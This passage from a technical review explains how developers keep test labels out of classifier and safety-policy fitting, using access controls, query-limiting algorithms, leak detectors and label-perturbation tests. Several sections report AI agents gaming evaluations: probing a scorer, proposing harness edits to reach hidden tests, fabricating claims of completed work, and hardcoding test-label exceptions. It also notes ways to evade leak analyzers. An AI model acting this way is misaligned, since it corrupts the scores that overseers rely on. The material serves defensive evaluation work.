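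*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) adds that permission barrier. The framework tests whether agents notice when information changes during a task, such as the location of a clinic appointment. The agent runs under a separate operating-system account with restricted file permissions and a fixed list of websites. Probes check whether it can reach the evaluator's files, and planted marker values help show whether anything has crossed the barrier.

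For 1,591 other tool calls by Claude Sonnet 5, the software logged only the tool's name, so Kadu and colleagues rely on the account's permissions to rule out a leak. They also can't reconstruct everything that the model's provider supplied to it. Suspicious reads were harder to detect than to block. In earlier experiments, they discarded four attempts under a rule against reading files that the software had not yet handed over, but a later check attributed all four to errors in the test software.

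In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hide the acceptance tests and reference implementations from teams of coding agents. The paper reports results separately for exposed cases, which test requirements the agents can see, and held-out cases, which test requirements withheld from them. The full system passed 25.89% of exposed cases and 17.28% of held-out ones. Agents would do worse on requirements they hadn't been told about even without overfitting to the visible ones, so the gap can't measure a leak, and a small gap would not rule one out.

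Developers can keep hidden tests in a store that releases them only to a program with a secret token. The token needs as much protection as the tests. If a developer sets it as an environment variable and starts the fitting process from the same terminal, that process inherits the token and can use it to read the tests.

*GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fitting process. Its system predicts a person's blood glucose 30 to 120 minutes ahead. For each forecast, a language model writes and runs its own analysis code, which may fit a small model to the person's history. The code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access, and can read only one file. That file contains only information from before the forecast, so the code cannot read the future glucose values.

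This works only if each sandbox contains a single case. The forecasts start an hour apart, so each forecast's file includes the answers to the previous forecast's 30-minute and 60-minute questions. An agent that could open both files would have half the answers to the earlier case. This leak is easier to avoid with a fitted safety policy, which usually has a fixed test set. Developers can keep the test labels off the fitting machine, which is the strongest of the four arrangements.

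### What each score reveals

Test scores can reveal labels that the fitting process cannot read. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 test cases and reports only whether a policy decided more than half of them correctly. A developer submits 500 policies, each deciding every case at random. The developer then reverses the decisions of every policy that got half or fewer right and combines all 500 by majority vote. The combined policy gets about 71% of the test cases right, although it is no better than a coin toss on new ones. With 100 submissions, the figure is about 60%. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions.

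More detailed replies reveal the labels faster. If the evaluator marks each block-or-allow decision as right or wrong, one reply reveals every label. If it reports the exact number of correct decisions, a developer can change one decision, resubmit the policy and learn that case's label from whether the number goes up. Rounding the score hides most single-decision changes, but one can still show if the score is close to a rounding boundary.

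The counting argument used earlier for pass-or-fail replies puts a price on each kind of reply. If each reply can take A values, k replies can lead to at most Aᵏ different policies. A 95% bound that covers all of them needs a margin of

√((k ln A + ln 20) / (2n)).

For 1,000 test cases, the margin is 0.039 with no replies, and increases as follows.

| Reply | After 1 reply | After 5 replies | After 20 replies |
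|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score to the nearest percent | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| Exact number correct | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.266 |

These are worst-case figures. Developers who aren't trying to extract labels will usually distort the result much less, but the figures still help in choosing a limit. Twenty pass-or-fail replies need a smaller margin than five scores rounded to the nearest percent. Rounding an exact score to the nearest percent helps only a little, so if developers need numerical scores, the best protection is to allow very few of them.

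In *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting advertisement clicks, the researchers choose models using validation data only. Before reading any test data, they commit a list of every model they will report, with a checksum for each file and a rule for interpreting the result. The evaluation code writes a receipt for each model before computing its test metrics, and will not overwrite a receipt or rerun after an interruption. The results include every listed model. The rule counts a difference from a competing model as a lead only if it is at least two standard errors, which also discourages the researchers from reacting to small differences.

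A limit on reading test labels can't undo earlier use of the test data. *ICare-DT* (2026), which forecasts the condition of intensive-care patients, keeps a registry of test reads and uses a read-once marker for scoring the labels. A second process later read the labels under the same marker to verify the scores, and reproduced 185,380 values. Only 41 approved files of aggregate results left the system, after a scan for patient identifiers. But the registry lists 27 earlier scientific reads of the same test split. The marker restricts the latest scoring run but doesn't remove any design choices that came from those earlier reads.

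### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two algorithms from 2015 allow many more queries by controlling what each reply contains. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the first, Thresholdout, in *The reusable holdout*. Developers can see a training set but can query the holdout set, which serves as the test set here, only through Thresholdout. For example, they might request the error rate of a particular policy.

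For each query, Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the comparison so that developers can't learn the exact threshold. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

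Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value, even if developers base each query on all the earlier answers. The number of holdout cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Developers can therefore ask many queries, as long as few of the answers expose overfitting.

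Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with training and holdout sets of 10,000 cases each, 10,000 variables, and labels unrelated to any of them. They chose variables whose apparent link to the label agreed in both sets. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on an ordinary reused holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

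The guarantee requires a lot of data. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure, the main term in the formula is ln(1,000/0.05)/0.05², or about 4,000 cases. The full requirement is this number multiplied by a constant and by the factor for the budget. To control recall, the developers would need that many harmful cases, but many safety tests have a few hundred at most.

Blum and Hardt designed the second algorithm, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It stores the lowest error rate so far. If a new submission improves on this by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds the new error rate and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Somebody who submits hundreds of random policies gets the same reply almost every time and learns very little about the test labels.

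The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the published figure is close to the true error rate of the best policy submitted so far. The guarantee doesn't cover the other policies. For k submissions and n test cases, the bound on the gap between the two figures is proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 100 submissions and 1,000 cases, this expression is 0.23, which is far too large to be useful even before multiplying by a constant. With a million cases it is 0.026. The Ladder may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but developers with a small test set can't rely on that when they claim to meet a safety limit.

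A leaderboard also ranks entries by a single number, while a safety policy usually has to limit both missed harms and false alarms. Developers could combine the two into one number, as in the earlier worked example, but the Ladder's guarantee would then cover only that number. For a test set of a few hundred or a thousand cases, it is simpler and safer to make every choice on separate validation data and score the test set once.

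### When an AI agent writes the fitting code

Access controls have to withstand code that searches for gaps. Although a person who writes fitting code will rarely try to break into the evaluator's storage, an AI agent told to raise a score may look for any way to do so. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how its scorer worked.

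*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent while another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the agent's harness, the program that supplies its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. Hidden tests determine whether the agent has solved a task, and the second model could edit the harness to insert those tests into the agent's prompt. The researchers disabled access to the tests in the original harness and added a gate that rejects new code if it detects an attempt to restore that access.

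The audit covered two sets of runs. In the main run, it found no access to hidden tests in the code of the five harnesses that the system had admitted. In a separate search with the agent's weights fixed, the gate rejected all six proposals over six rounds for trying to restore access, so the search admitted no new harness.

Chen and colleagues caution that inspecting the code doesn't rule out other channels, and that six rejections don't establish a general success rate for such attacks or show that both safeguards are necessary. A gate that misses 39% of attempts would still catch six independent attempts in a row 5% of the time. The same model wrote all six, so they were not independent, and a different model might have hidden its attempts better. The result shows, however, that an AI system's attempts to reach hidden tests can be common enough to stop a search.

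A gate that inspects code has to recognize every way of reaching the tests. If the tests are on a machine that the harness can't reach, no rewritten harness can insert them into a prompt. The scores would still carry information about the tests, because the agent trains on numerical rewards, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated validation can overfit the choice of harness. An agent can also learn to exploit a flawed score quickly. In an earlier pilot, where the reward combined test results with a judge's verdict, the rate of fabricated claims of completed work rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

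Scoring limits should apply to the test set as a whole, however many accounts or agents use it. If ten agents each receive 20 pass-or-fail replies and share them, the fitting process has received 200 replies. For 1,000 test cases, this raises the margin from 0.092 to 0.266, the same as for 20 exact scores. The count should also carry over when an agent starts a new session with notes from an earlier one.

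## Finding forbidden label use in the pipeline's code

Many developers fit and test a policy in the same notebook, where the code needs the test labels to compute a score. Three kinds of tool can check such code for misuse of the labels: static analysis examines the code without running it, workflow rules make a library block certain calls, and runtime guards track the test data while the program runs.

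A short example brings out the differences. X holds numerical features of a set of requests, and y is 1 for the harmful ones.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn import metrics
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=0)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
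scores = model.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1]

precision, recall, thresholds = metrics.precision_recall_curve(y_test, scores)
f1 = 2 * precision * recall / np.maximum(precision + recall, 1e-9)
best = np.argmax(f1)
print("threshold:", thresholds[best], "F1:", f1[best])
```

The split is correct, and the model trains only on the training data. The leak is in the `argmax` line, which picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set. The last line then reports that same F1. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) say in *Gate AI*, a vendor's preprint, that published evaluations of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors often tune the threshold separately for each dataset.

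### Static analysis

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built an analyzer that follows each dataset through a notebook's code to the calls that train or score a model. It distinguishes operations by what they do to rows. They classified the functions of common Python libraries by hand. Taking an average or selecting features combines rows and so can carry information between them, while replacing a missing value with a fixed number can't, because it handles each row separately. Oversampling makes new rows from old ones, which can put related rows on both sides of a later split.

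The analyzer then applies three rules:

- Overlap leakage: all the data used to score a model shares rows with its training data.
- Preprocessing leakage: the training data contains a result computed by combining rows that include test data.
- Multi-test leakage: the notebook has no test data that it scores only once.

Validation and test data go through the same functions, so they can't be told apart from the code alone. As a workaround, the analyzer's multi-test rule counts data as validation data if the notebook scores it repeatedly or inside a loop.

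These rules would not flag the example, because it calls `predict_proba` on the test set once, outside any loop, and the `argmax` line only compares numbers computed from the result. If the developer had put that call inside a loop over thresholds, the multi-test rule would apply, although the leak would be the same.

Yang and colleagues tested the analyzer on 100 randomly chosen notebooks that one of them had labeled by hand. It ran on 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, a precision of 97.6%. It missed 19 others, so its recall was 67.8%. Its overall accuracy was 92.9%, counting three yes-or-no decisions per notebook, but a tool that never gave a warning would have scored 79%. The recall figure may be too high, because a second researcher reviewed only the notebooks where the hand labels and the analyzer disagreed, so any leak that both had missed would not have been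 counted.

The analyzer reported at least one leak in 29.6% of 107,603 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. It reported multi-test leakage in 18.5%, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap leakage in 6.5%. Even among tutorials, 16.2% had at least one reported leak. These figures are five years old, and they count coding patterns rather than inflated scores. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, the leak often made little or no difference to accuracy.

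The figures also don't measure test-label leakage. The most common sources of preprocessing leakage, such as rescaling, read the test inputs but not the labels, so a policy fitted that way can still satisfy label independence. On the other hand, the rules miss several real uses of test labels:

- choosing a threshold from scores that the notebook computes once, as in the example
- removing training cases on the basis of test labels, as MAGIC's preprocessing did, because the analyzer treats all filters as harmless
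- saving a value derived from the labels to a file and loading it later
- editing a cell and rerunning it after seeing the score, because only the last version stays in the notebook
- using an input that gives away the label, such as a revealing record name

*LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) turned the analyzer into a plugin for PyCharm, a Python code editor. The plugin highlights leaks in the open file and offers quick fixes, such as moving the split above the feature selection. For multi-test leakage, it gives each use of the test data a new variable name and adds a note to load new data. This works only if the developer has new labeled cases. Loading the same file under each name would leave the leak in place and probably remove the warning, since the analyzer doesn't compare file contents.

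*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the plugin for notebooks in Visual Studio Code, another editor, and lets developers ask an AI assistant for a fix. The automatic fixes need checking. In the paper's example of a repaired multi-test leak, the code applies feature selection to the new test data but then scores the model on the data from before that step. Neither paper retested the analyzer's accuracy. Eight volunteers tried the original plugin and three tried version 2.0.

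### Workflow rules

*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) instead describes a library that stops with an error when a program makes a forbidden call. The grammar reduces model development to eight operations and marks each table of data with its role. The `split` operation divides a table into parts tagged train, valid and test, with a fourth tag, dev, for the training and validation data together. It stores a fingerprint of each part's contents in a registry. Later operations look up the fingerprint, so a table keeps its role even if another library strips the tag.

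| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| `fit` and `prepare` (preprocessing) | Reject test data and any table that has not gone through `split` |
| `evaluate` | Rejects test data but scores validation data any number of times |
| `assess` | Scores each test set once and rejects a second call, even for a different model |
| `predict` and `explain` | Accept any data |

A developer who called `evaluate` on the test set to compare thresholds would get an error on the first attempt. But prediction has no guard, so the developer could still get the model's scores on the test set, take the labels from the same table and run the example's `argmax` line in numpy.

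The R version of the library has a function that chooses a threshold, by default the one with the best F1. Its manual, Roth's *Supervised Learning with Mandatory Splits and Seeds* (2026), uses validation data in the example but mentions no check that rejects test data. Another function, `validate`, tests a model against a rule such as accuracy above 0.85. The documentation of Roth's Python package *mlw* (2026) recommends running `validate` on the test set before deployment. The R manual's entry for `validate` mentions no limit on repeat calls. Without a limit, a developer could keep changing the rule until the pass-or-fail results revealed the exact score.

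Roth lists several other ways around the rules. A user can switch the guards off. The registry lasts for one session, so restarting the program clears the record that a test set has been used. Splitting the same data again with a different seed produces a test set that looks new, but its cases may have been in the old test set or the training data.

Roth also claims that the grammar rejects feature selection on all the labeled data before the split, but under the grammar's specification this leak should usually go undetected. `split` accepts any table and registers the parts it produces, so `fit` accepts them too. The paper concedes this for features that a developer computes by hand before the split. This matters because selecting features by their link to the label was one of the more damaging leaks in Sharma's experiments.

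Roth has not yet tested whether the grammar reduces leaks in practice but proposes an experiment comparing students who use it with students who use scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

### Runtime guards

With *foldguard*, the developer marks the test set once, and the mark passes to whatever the program computes from it, including predictions and metrics. The program may compute and report a score, but *foldguard* stops it when marked data reaches a fit, a branch such as an `if` statement, or a selection such as `argmax`. In the example, *foldguard* should stop the program at the `argmax` line and report SELECT_ON_EVAL, which means that the code used evaluation data to select something.

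The package's demonstration covers three leaks, each on the same data, model and split as its clean version.

| What the test set was used to choose | Measure | Leaky score | Clean score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training epoch | AUROC | 0.789 | 0.726 | DECISION_ON_EVAL |
| Calibrator | AUROC | 0.767 | 0.734 | FIT_ON_EVAL |
| Threshold | F1 | 0.727 | 0.681 | SELECT_ON_EVAL |

These scores come from a single random seed, so the sizes of the gaps mean little. Isotonic regression, the calibration method in the package's example code, can raise AUROC because it gives neighboring cases the same score when their order conflicts with the labels. AUROC counts a tie as half right, so turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties raises it.

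Version 0.1.0 is a first release by one author, who wrote most of it with Claude. The author also ran the tests and reported the results, trying the guard on 30 public evaluation pipelines, ten run directly and 20 with their evaluation code retyped. The guard flagged the leak on the exact line in 15 of the 23 pipelines that had one, and in 20 after the author rewrote the leaks using operations the guard can follow. The release fixes some of the causes of the missed leaks, so it may now catch more than 15 in the original code. The author has not named the pipelines, so outsiders can't check these results.

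Some branches on test data are legitimate, such as stopping the program if a label is missing. Developers can exempt these lines by giving a reason. *foldguard* logs the reason and the line's location for reviewers to check.

### What each method catches

Static analysis and runtime guards are useful together because each can catch leaks that the other misses.

| Leak | Static analysis | Workflow grammar | Runtime guard |
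|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test data | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Selecting features on all labels before the split | Caught | Missed if the table then goes through `split` | Missed, because the mark comes too late |
| Choosing a threshold as in the example | Missed | Missed if the developer computes F1 outside the library | Caught |

These entries assume that the code uses functions the tool supports. Unsupported libraries caused six of the static analyzer's 19 misses. *foldguard* doesn't cover training loops in PyTorch or Keras, which is a serious gap because many guardrail classifiers are neural networks. It could still catch a threshold chosen afterwards in numpy using test labels, as long as those labels were still marked.

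Developers can make threshold leaks easier to catch by choosing the threshold through a `fit` call. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes a tool that does this by cross-validation on the data it receives. With `cv="prefit"`, the tool skips cross-validation and tunes the threshold of an already trained classifier on all the data it receives. Passing in the test set would recreate the leak in the example, but *foldguard* could catch it because it checks every scikit-learn `fit` call. Static analysis could also catch it if someone added the tool to the analyzer's list of functions.

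False alarms are hard to compare across tools. Only one of the static analyzer's 41 warnings in the hand-labeled sample was wrong, but harmless rescaling was labeled as a leak in that sample. *foldguard* raised 10 false alarms on seven pipelines that its author had picked as clean. All 10 were inside hand-written metrics that sort or branch on their inputs, and *foldguard* now exempts the most common kind. The grammar can also block sound procedures. For example, `assess` would reject all but the first of the models that the *FLMNet* researchers listed in advance.

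All three methods can lose track of labels when data leaves the program. Saving a model and loading it again caused three of the static analyzer's misses. The grammar should recognize an unchanged table that a program reloads in the same session, but it cannot recognize a threshold computed from that table. *foldguard* loses its mark without warning when a program saves data in Python's pickle format, or even when it calls `np.asarray`, a routine numpy conversion. None of the three methods can follow labels into a database query or a shell script. The grammar exists in both Python and R, but its registry covers only one session, so a role assigned in Python doesn't carry over to R.

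None of the three can detect thresholds that a developer picks by eye, although the grammar helps a little by limiting how many test scores `assess` will return. *foldguard* logs an event when a program prints a marked number, so a reviewer can see that someone had the chance to read it.

These tools are also easy to evade on purpose. Yang and colleagues point out that code can get past their analyzer by passing data through a file or by generating other code as it runs. An AI agent that writes fitting code could do either, so its account still needs permissions that block access to the test labels. Refitting the policy with changed test labels and comparing the results can also expose a leak that the code hides, because the comparison works without identifying how the labels got in.

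## Changing the test labels and refitting

A label-perturbation test changes the test labels, repeats the whole fit and checks whether the resulting policy is the same. It should be the same if the test labels played no part in the fitting.

Security researchers check programs for noninterference in a similar way, by running a program twice with different secrets and comparing the public outputs. *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains that refuting noninterference takes at least two runs, because the property concerns what the program would have done with another secret.

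The term also has an unrelated meaning. The "label-perturbation stress test" in *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (2026) deliberately mislabels 1,558 records in an auction study, then recalibrates to measure how much labeling errors change the results. The labels in that study legitimately affect the outcome.

### The test step by step

1. Record the split, and fix the fitting data, the test inputs, the random seed and the software environment.
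2. Run the whole pipeline. Save the policy and the intermediate values behind it, such as the selected features, each checkpoint's score and the cost at each threshold.
3. Change the test labels in the raw data and leave everything else alone.
4. Delete all caches and derived files.
5. Rerun every step from the raw data.
6. Compare the two policies, then the intermediate values.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with other changes to the labels.
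8. Plant a leak in a copy of the pipeline and check that the test now fails.

The first step fixes the split because many splitting functions use the labels to put the same share of harmful cases in each part. Such a function would produce a different split if the labels changed, and the policy could differ for that reason alone.

The labels have to change in every copy the pipeline might read. If the developers edit one copy and the fitting code reads another, the test will pass even if the fit depends on the test labels. The final test score helps to catch this mistake. The evaluator computes it after the fit, so it can change even when the fitted policy doesn't, and it usually should.

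In step 6, matching digests show that two policy files are identical. Different digests need further checking, because even a date saved in the file can change the digest. Some fits also vary from run to run when nothing has changed, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms.

Developers can run this test with two invented sets of labels, because label independence must hold for any two sets. They can therefore finish the test before anyone opens the true labels, and if it fails, they can repair the pipeline without having used up the test set. A protocol for brain-recording experiments, *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026), follows this order. It feeds the locked pipeline synthetic recordings that are flat before a certain moment and contain controlled activity after it. The researchers may open the real labels only if the later activity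 changes the pipeline's earlier measurements by no more than a tolerance they fixed in advance. They must also report the result of this check however the experiment turns out.

Deleting derived files is even more important when the test labels are replaced with invented ones, because a file computed from the real labels would be the same in both runs, so comparing them would not reveal that the fitting used it.

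### Which changes to make

A leak shows up only if the new labels lead the pipeline to a different result. *HyperGI* (2021), a tool that finds and repairs information leaks in programs, gives the example of a program that receives one secret side and two public sides, 3 and 4, and reports the type of triangle. The answer "scalene", meaning that no two sides are equal, reveals that the secret side is neither 3 nor 4. But a tester who tries 5 and then 6 gets "scalene" both times and misses the leak, which trying 3 would have exposed.

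The same applies to test labels, and each way of changing them has its own blind spots.

| Change | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every label | Reverses most choices based on the labels | Choices that ignore the direction of a link between inputs and labels |
| Permute the labels | Developers can repeat it with new random orders | A policy that uses only the share of harmful cases |
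| Give every case the same label | Changes the share of harmful cases as much as possible | Leaks that this particular label does not trigger |
| Delete the labels | Often causes an error at the line that reads them | Code that handles the error and continues |
| Replace each label with a unique marker | Shows where a label went | Values computed from the labels |

Permuting the test labels doesn't change how many cases are harmful or benign. Suppose a pipeline calculates from the labels that 40% of the test cases are harmful and sets its threshold to block the 40% with the highest scores. Permuting the labels won't move that threshold, but flipping them will, because the harmful share becomes 60%. If half the test cases are harmful, as in many balanced benchmarks, flipping doesn't change the share either, so developers need to change the labels in a way that does.

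Flipping can also miss a pipeline's use of the test labels when the pipeline selects features by their absolute correlation with those labels. Flipping changes the sign of each correlation but not its strength, so the pipeline selects the same features. A permutation would probably change the selection.

Deleting the test labels comes closest to the definition of noninterference. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) defines this property for machine-learning systems by comparing the full dataset with a hypothetical one containing only the permitted items. If the fit still works normally without the test labels and returns the same policy, it did not need them.

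But deleting test labels can also cause false alarms. In the graph benchmark that Lu and Yan studied, periodic evaluations on test graphs draw random numbers from the same generators as training. If missing labels made the pipeline skip those evaluations, training would continue with different random numbers and produce a different model, even though no test label had influenced it. Lu and Yan removed this side effect by saving each generator's state before an evaluation and restoring it afterwards. In their tests of each type of training loop, the training losses then matched those from runs with no test evaluations.

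The unique markers in the last row are called sentinels. Developers might replace each label with a different random string, then search every log, request, saved file and output for those strings. A match shows which label leaked and where it ended up, which a changed threshold can't do. Sentinels work well for pipelines that pass text to a language model. They are less useful for numerical code, which may reject a string as a label, and they can't trace a threshold or an average that the pipeline calculated from the labels.

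### The monitor with changed labels

The monitor from the earlier worked example can use a threshold t of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each harmful case it misses adds 5 to the loss, and each benign case it blocks adds 1. The clean fit uses only the calibration set, the pooled fit adds the test set, and the test-only fit uses only the test set. Each entry below gives the chosen threshold, followed in brackets by its loss on the data used for that fit.

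| Test labels | Clean fit | Pooled fit | Test-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 (3) | 0.5 (8) | 0.7 (0) |
| Flipped | 0.3 (3) | 0.3 (7) | 0.3 (4) |
| All benign | 0.3 (3) | 0.5 (12) | 0.7 (4) |
| All harmful | 0.3 (3) | 0.3 (3) | 0.3 (0) |

Flipping the test labels moves the pooled threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 and the test-only threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, which shows that both fits used the test labels. The threshold fitted without them stays at 0.3.

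Setting every label to benign moves neither threshold, so a developer who tried only this change would pass two leaking pipelines. Fitting lowers the monitor's threshold only when harmful cases score below it. The five test cases that score below 0.5 were already labeled benign, so the change adds no harmful cases there that would lower the threshold in the pooled fit.

The costs reveal the leaks even though the thresholds don't change. The lowest cost rises from 8 to 12 in the pooled fit and from 0 to 4 in the test-only fit, but stays at 3 in the clean one. This is why the test compares intermediate values as well as policies. A changed intermediate value shows that the labels reached the fitting process, but it doesn't prove that the policy depends on them, since a pipeline might print the test cost and never use it. The developers should find out what the value is for.

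The pooled threshold moves exactly when at least one of those five low-scoring test cases becomes harmful. Four harmful labels can be distributed among ten test cases in 210 ways, and only five of those leave all the low-scoring cases benign. Randomly permuting the test labels therefore exposes this leak 98% of the time, compared with half the time for flipping one label chosen at random.

### How many changes are enough

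Suppose each random change to the labels exposes a particular leak with probability p. If the developers draw m changes independently, the chance that all of them miss the leak is

(1 − p)ᵐ.

If each random change has probability p = 0.5 of exposing a leak, five changes bring the chance of missing it below 5%. For p = 0.2 it takes 14 changes, and for p = 0.05 it takes 59. The developers don't know p, so a pipeline that passes 14 random changes may still contain a leak that shows up less than a fifth of the time. These counts apply only if each change is a new random draw, because repeating the same flip adds nothing if the fit is deterministic.

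For some leaks, p is zero for one kind of label change and quite large for another. Suppose a script fits t = 0.3 on the monitor's calibration set, checks the test cost, and raises t to 0.5 if the cost is above 3. At t = 0.3 the monitor blocks all ten test cases, so the cost is the number of benign ones. Six cases are benign under the original labels, so the script raises t to 0.5. There are four benign cases after flipping every label, six after any permutation, and ten if every case is labeled benign. The cost is above 3 each time, so the script still raises t to 0.5 and the policy doesn't change.

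If the developers instead toss a coin for each label, three or fewer cases will be benign 17% of the time, and t will stay at 0.3. Sixteen such draws bring the chance of missing the leak below 5%. Labeling all ten cases harmful exposes the leak at once, because the cost drops to 0. Pipelines often react to a bad score and leave a good one alone, so it helps to include a set of labels that agrees with every decision the policy makes.

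Developers could try all 1,024 possible sets of labels for ten test cases, but they can't try every set for a thousand, so passing the test can't prove that there is no leak. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, proves a related limit for trading systems tested on historical data, where the usual leak is information from after a decision. If the time at which an item becomes available can depend on the data, a search can eventually confirm any leak that exists, but no procedure can confirm the absence of leaks in every clean pipeline. Fonseca also describes a narrower class of pipelines for which a check of the code can guarantee no look-ahead.

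Each change requires a complete refit, which takes seconds for a threshold but may take days for a large neural network. Developers can test most of the changes on a small sample of the data with shorter training, because a line of code that reads the test labels will usually do so at any scale. They should still test a few at full size. A short run may, for example, finish before the pipeline reaches its early-stopping rule and so never execute the line that reads the test labels.

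### Planting a leak

When the test finds no difference, the pipeline may be free of leaks, or the test may be broken. It might compare a file with itself or change labels that no part of the pipeline reads. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, addresses this problem in its automated checks for columns that reveal the label. Each check has a positive control, which recreates the leak that the check should catch, and a negative control, which must not trigger it.

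For the monitor, developers could plant a leak by adding the test set to the calibration data in a copy of the pipeline. Flipping the labels should then move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If the test used only the all-benign labels and compared only thresholds, it would miss the leak, and the developers would know they needed a better set of label changes. The negative control is a second run of the original pipeline with the same labels, which should produce the same policy.

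*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on an R package for medical data, plants a leak with one extra line of code. The example uses 40 simulated subjects with three measurements each, and predictors that are mostly noise. The extra line adds a column with each subject's average outcome, including outcomes from the held-out test data. This raises the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92.

Such a leak should go into the pipeline as code that runs again with every refit. If the developers calculate the column once and save it, changing the labels later will not affect it, and the test will pass for the wrong reason. A leak this strong is also easy to find, so catching it is only weak evidence that the test would catch weaker ones.

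The planted leak has to resemble the leaks the developers worry about. *CleanScore* (2026) audits language models for benchmark questions in their training data by rewriting the questions. The researchers deliberately contaminated a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on a multiple-choice science benchmark. The audit detected none of the 49 points of contamination because the rewriting left the answer options unchanged. When the researchers contaminated half the questions in an experiment with another model and benchmark, the audit's estimate moved by 0.033, less than the 0.057 it needed to detect an effect reliably.

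Planting leaks of several sizes shows the smallest leak the test can find. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for policies that learn by imitation and must remember something they can no longer see. The researchers leaked varying amounts of the hidden information into the policies' observations and trained 16 policies for each amount. A possible sign of a leak was a policy storing less in memory than the task should require. Some policies trained with the leak stored as much as a solution without it would need, so this sign could miss them. The paper describes its results as alarm rates, "not a leakage certificate".

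### Labels that got in before the change

The most direct use of such tests on a benchmark comes from Grynets and colleagues. Their benchmark asks language models to find errors in descriptions of database code, but the original record names revealed those errors. After replacing the names, they wrote two automatic tests. The first puts a unique sentinel in every cell that holds an answer, then checks that none appears in the requests to the models, the logs or the output tables. The second rewrites all the labels and checks that the requests and outputs remain byte-for-byte identical.

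Comparing the requests is a strong check because the models get information about a record only through them. Outputs are harder to compare because, even with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0, each of the three models gave inconsistent verdicts on between 2 and 6 of the 247 held-out records over three runs. The outputs will reliably match only if the test uses recorded or simulated replies.

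However, the two tests might not have caught the leak that prompted them, because the names already contained the answers. If a test changed the label cells but kept the old names, the requests would stay the same and no sentinel would appear in them. To expose the leak, the test would have to generate new names from the changed labels, as the original process had.

Their tests also apply to the models' answers, and those models were not fitted to the benchmark. The benchmark includes one fitted policy, a rule that flags descriptions shorter than a threshold. Grynets and colleagues fitted that threshold separately for each of 19 quality measures, using the development half of the data. A label-perturbation test of this rule would change the labels in the held-out half, refit all 19 thresholds and check that none had moved.

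*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a test that changes the labels too late. A coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna wrote Python programs to classify simulated case descriptions. In one version, the agent received 50 labeled training examples, a file with all 500 test cases and their labels, and instructions to maximize accuracy on those test cases. Dai and colleagues then kept the finished programs fixed and altered or removed the file.

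One program predicted whether a company would default on its debts. It looked up each test case in the file and returned the stored answer, so its accuracy was 100%. Flipping the labels changed all 500 predictions and reduced its accuracy to zero. Removing the file changed only 81 predictions and reduced its accuracy to 83.8%, because the program used a general rule when the file was missing.

Another program predicted whether an AI worker had hidden a secret letter in a file name. It applied a sensible rule that on its own would have classified 489 of the 500 test cases correctly. The other eleven were innocent file names that happened to contain the letter in the right place. The agent had copied their identifiers into the program as exceptions, which brought the accuracy to 100%. Flipping the labels in the label file, or removing the file, changed none of the predictions.

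The second program would pass any test that changes the labels after the agent has finished. The fit here is the agent's whole session, from reading the data to writing the program, so a valid test has to change the labels, start a new session, and compare the programs or their predictions. If those eleven cases had carried the opposite label, the rule would have been right about them, and the agent would have had no reason to list them. The agent may write different programs from the same data in different sessions, so the developers would need to run several sessions with each set of labels and compare the results.

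In this experiment, the score alone was suspicious. Because the data were simulated, Dai and colleagues could calculate that the best possible rule would average 98.2% on these inputs. A program that had not used the test labels would get all 500 right only about once in 10,000 attempts. With real data, nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, so a reviewer would have to read the program to find the list of exceptions.

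The test covers only the steps that run again after the labels change, so earlier choices by people or agents remain untested unless someone can repeat them. Developers can rerun an agent's session, but not a person's past decisions. Suppose somebody chose 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the monitor's candidate thresholds after looking at a plot of the test scores and labels. Every rerun would start from those three candidates, the clean fit would return 0.3 for any test labels, and the test would pass even though the labels had influenced the candidates. The test would also miss the influence of test labels on an old decision to add a feature or drop a data source.

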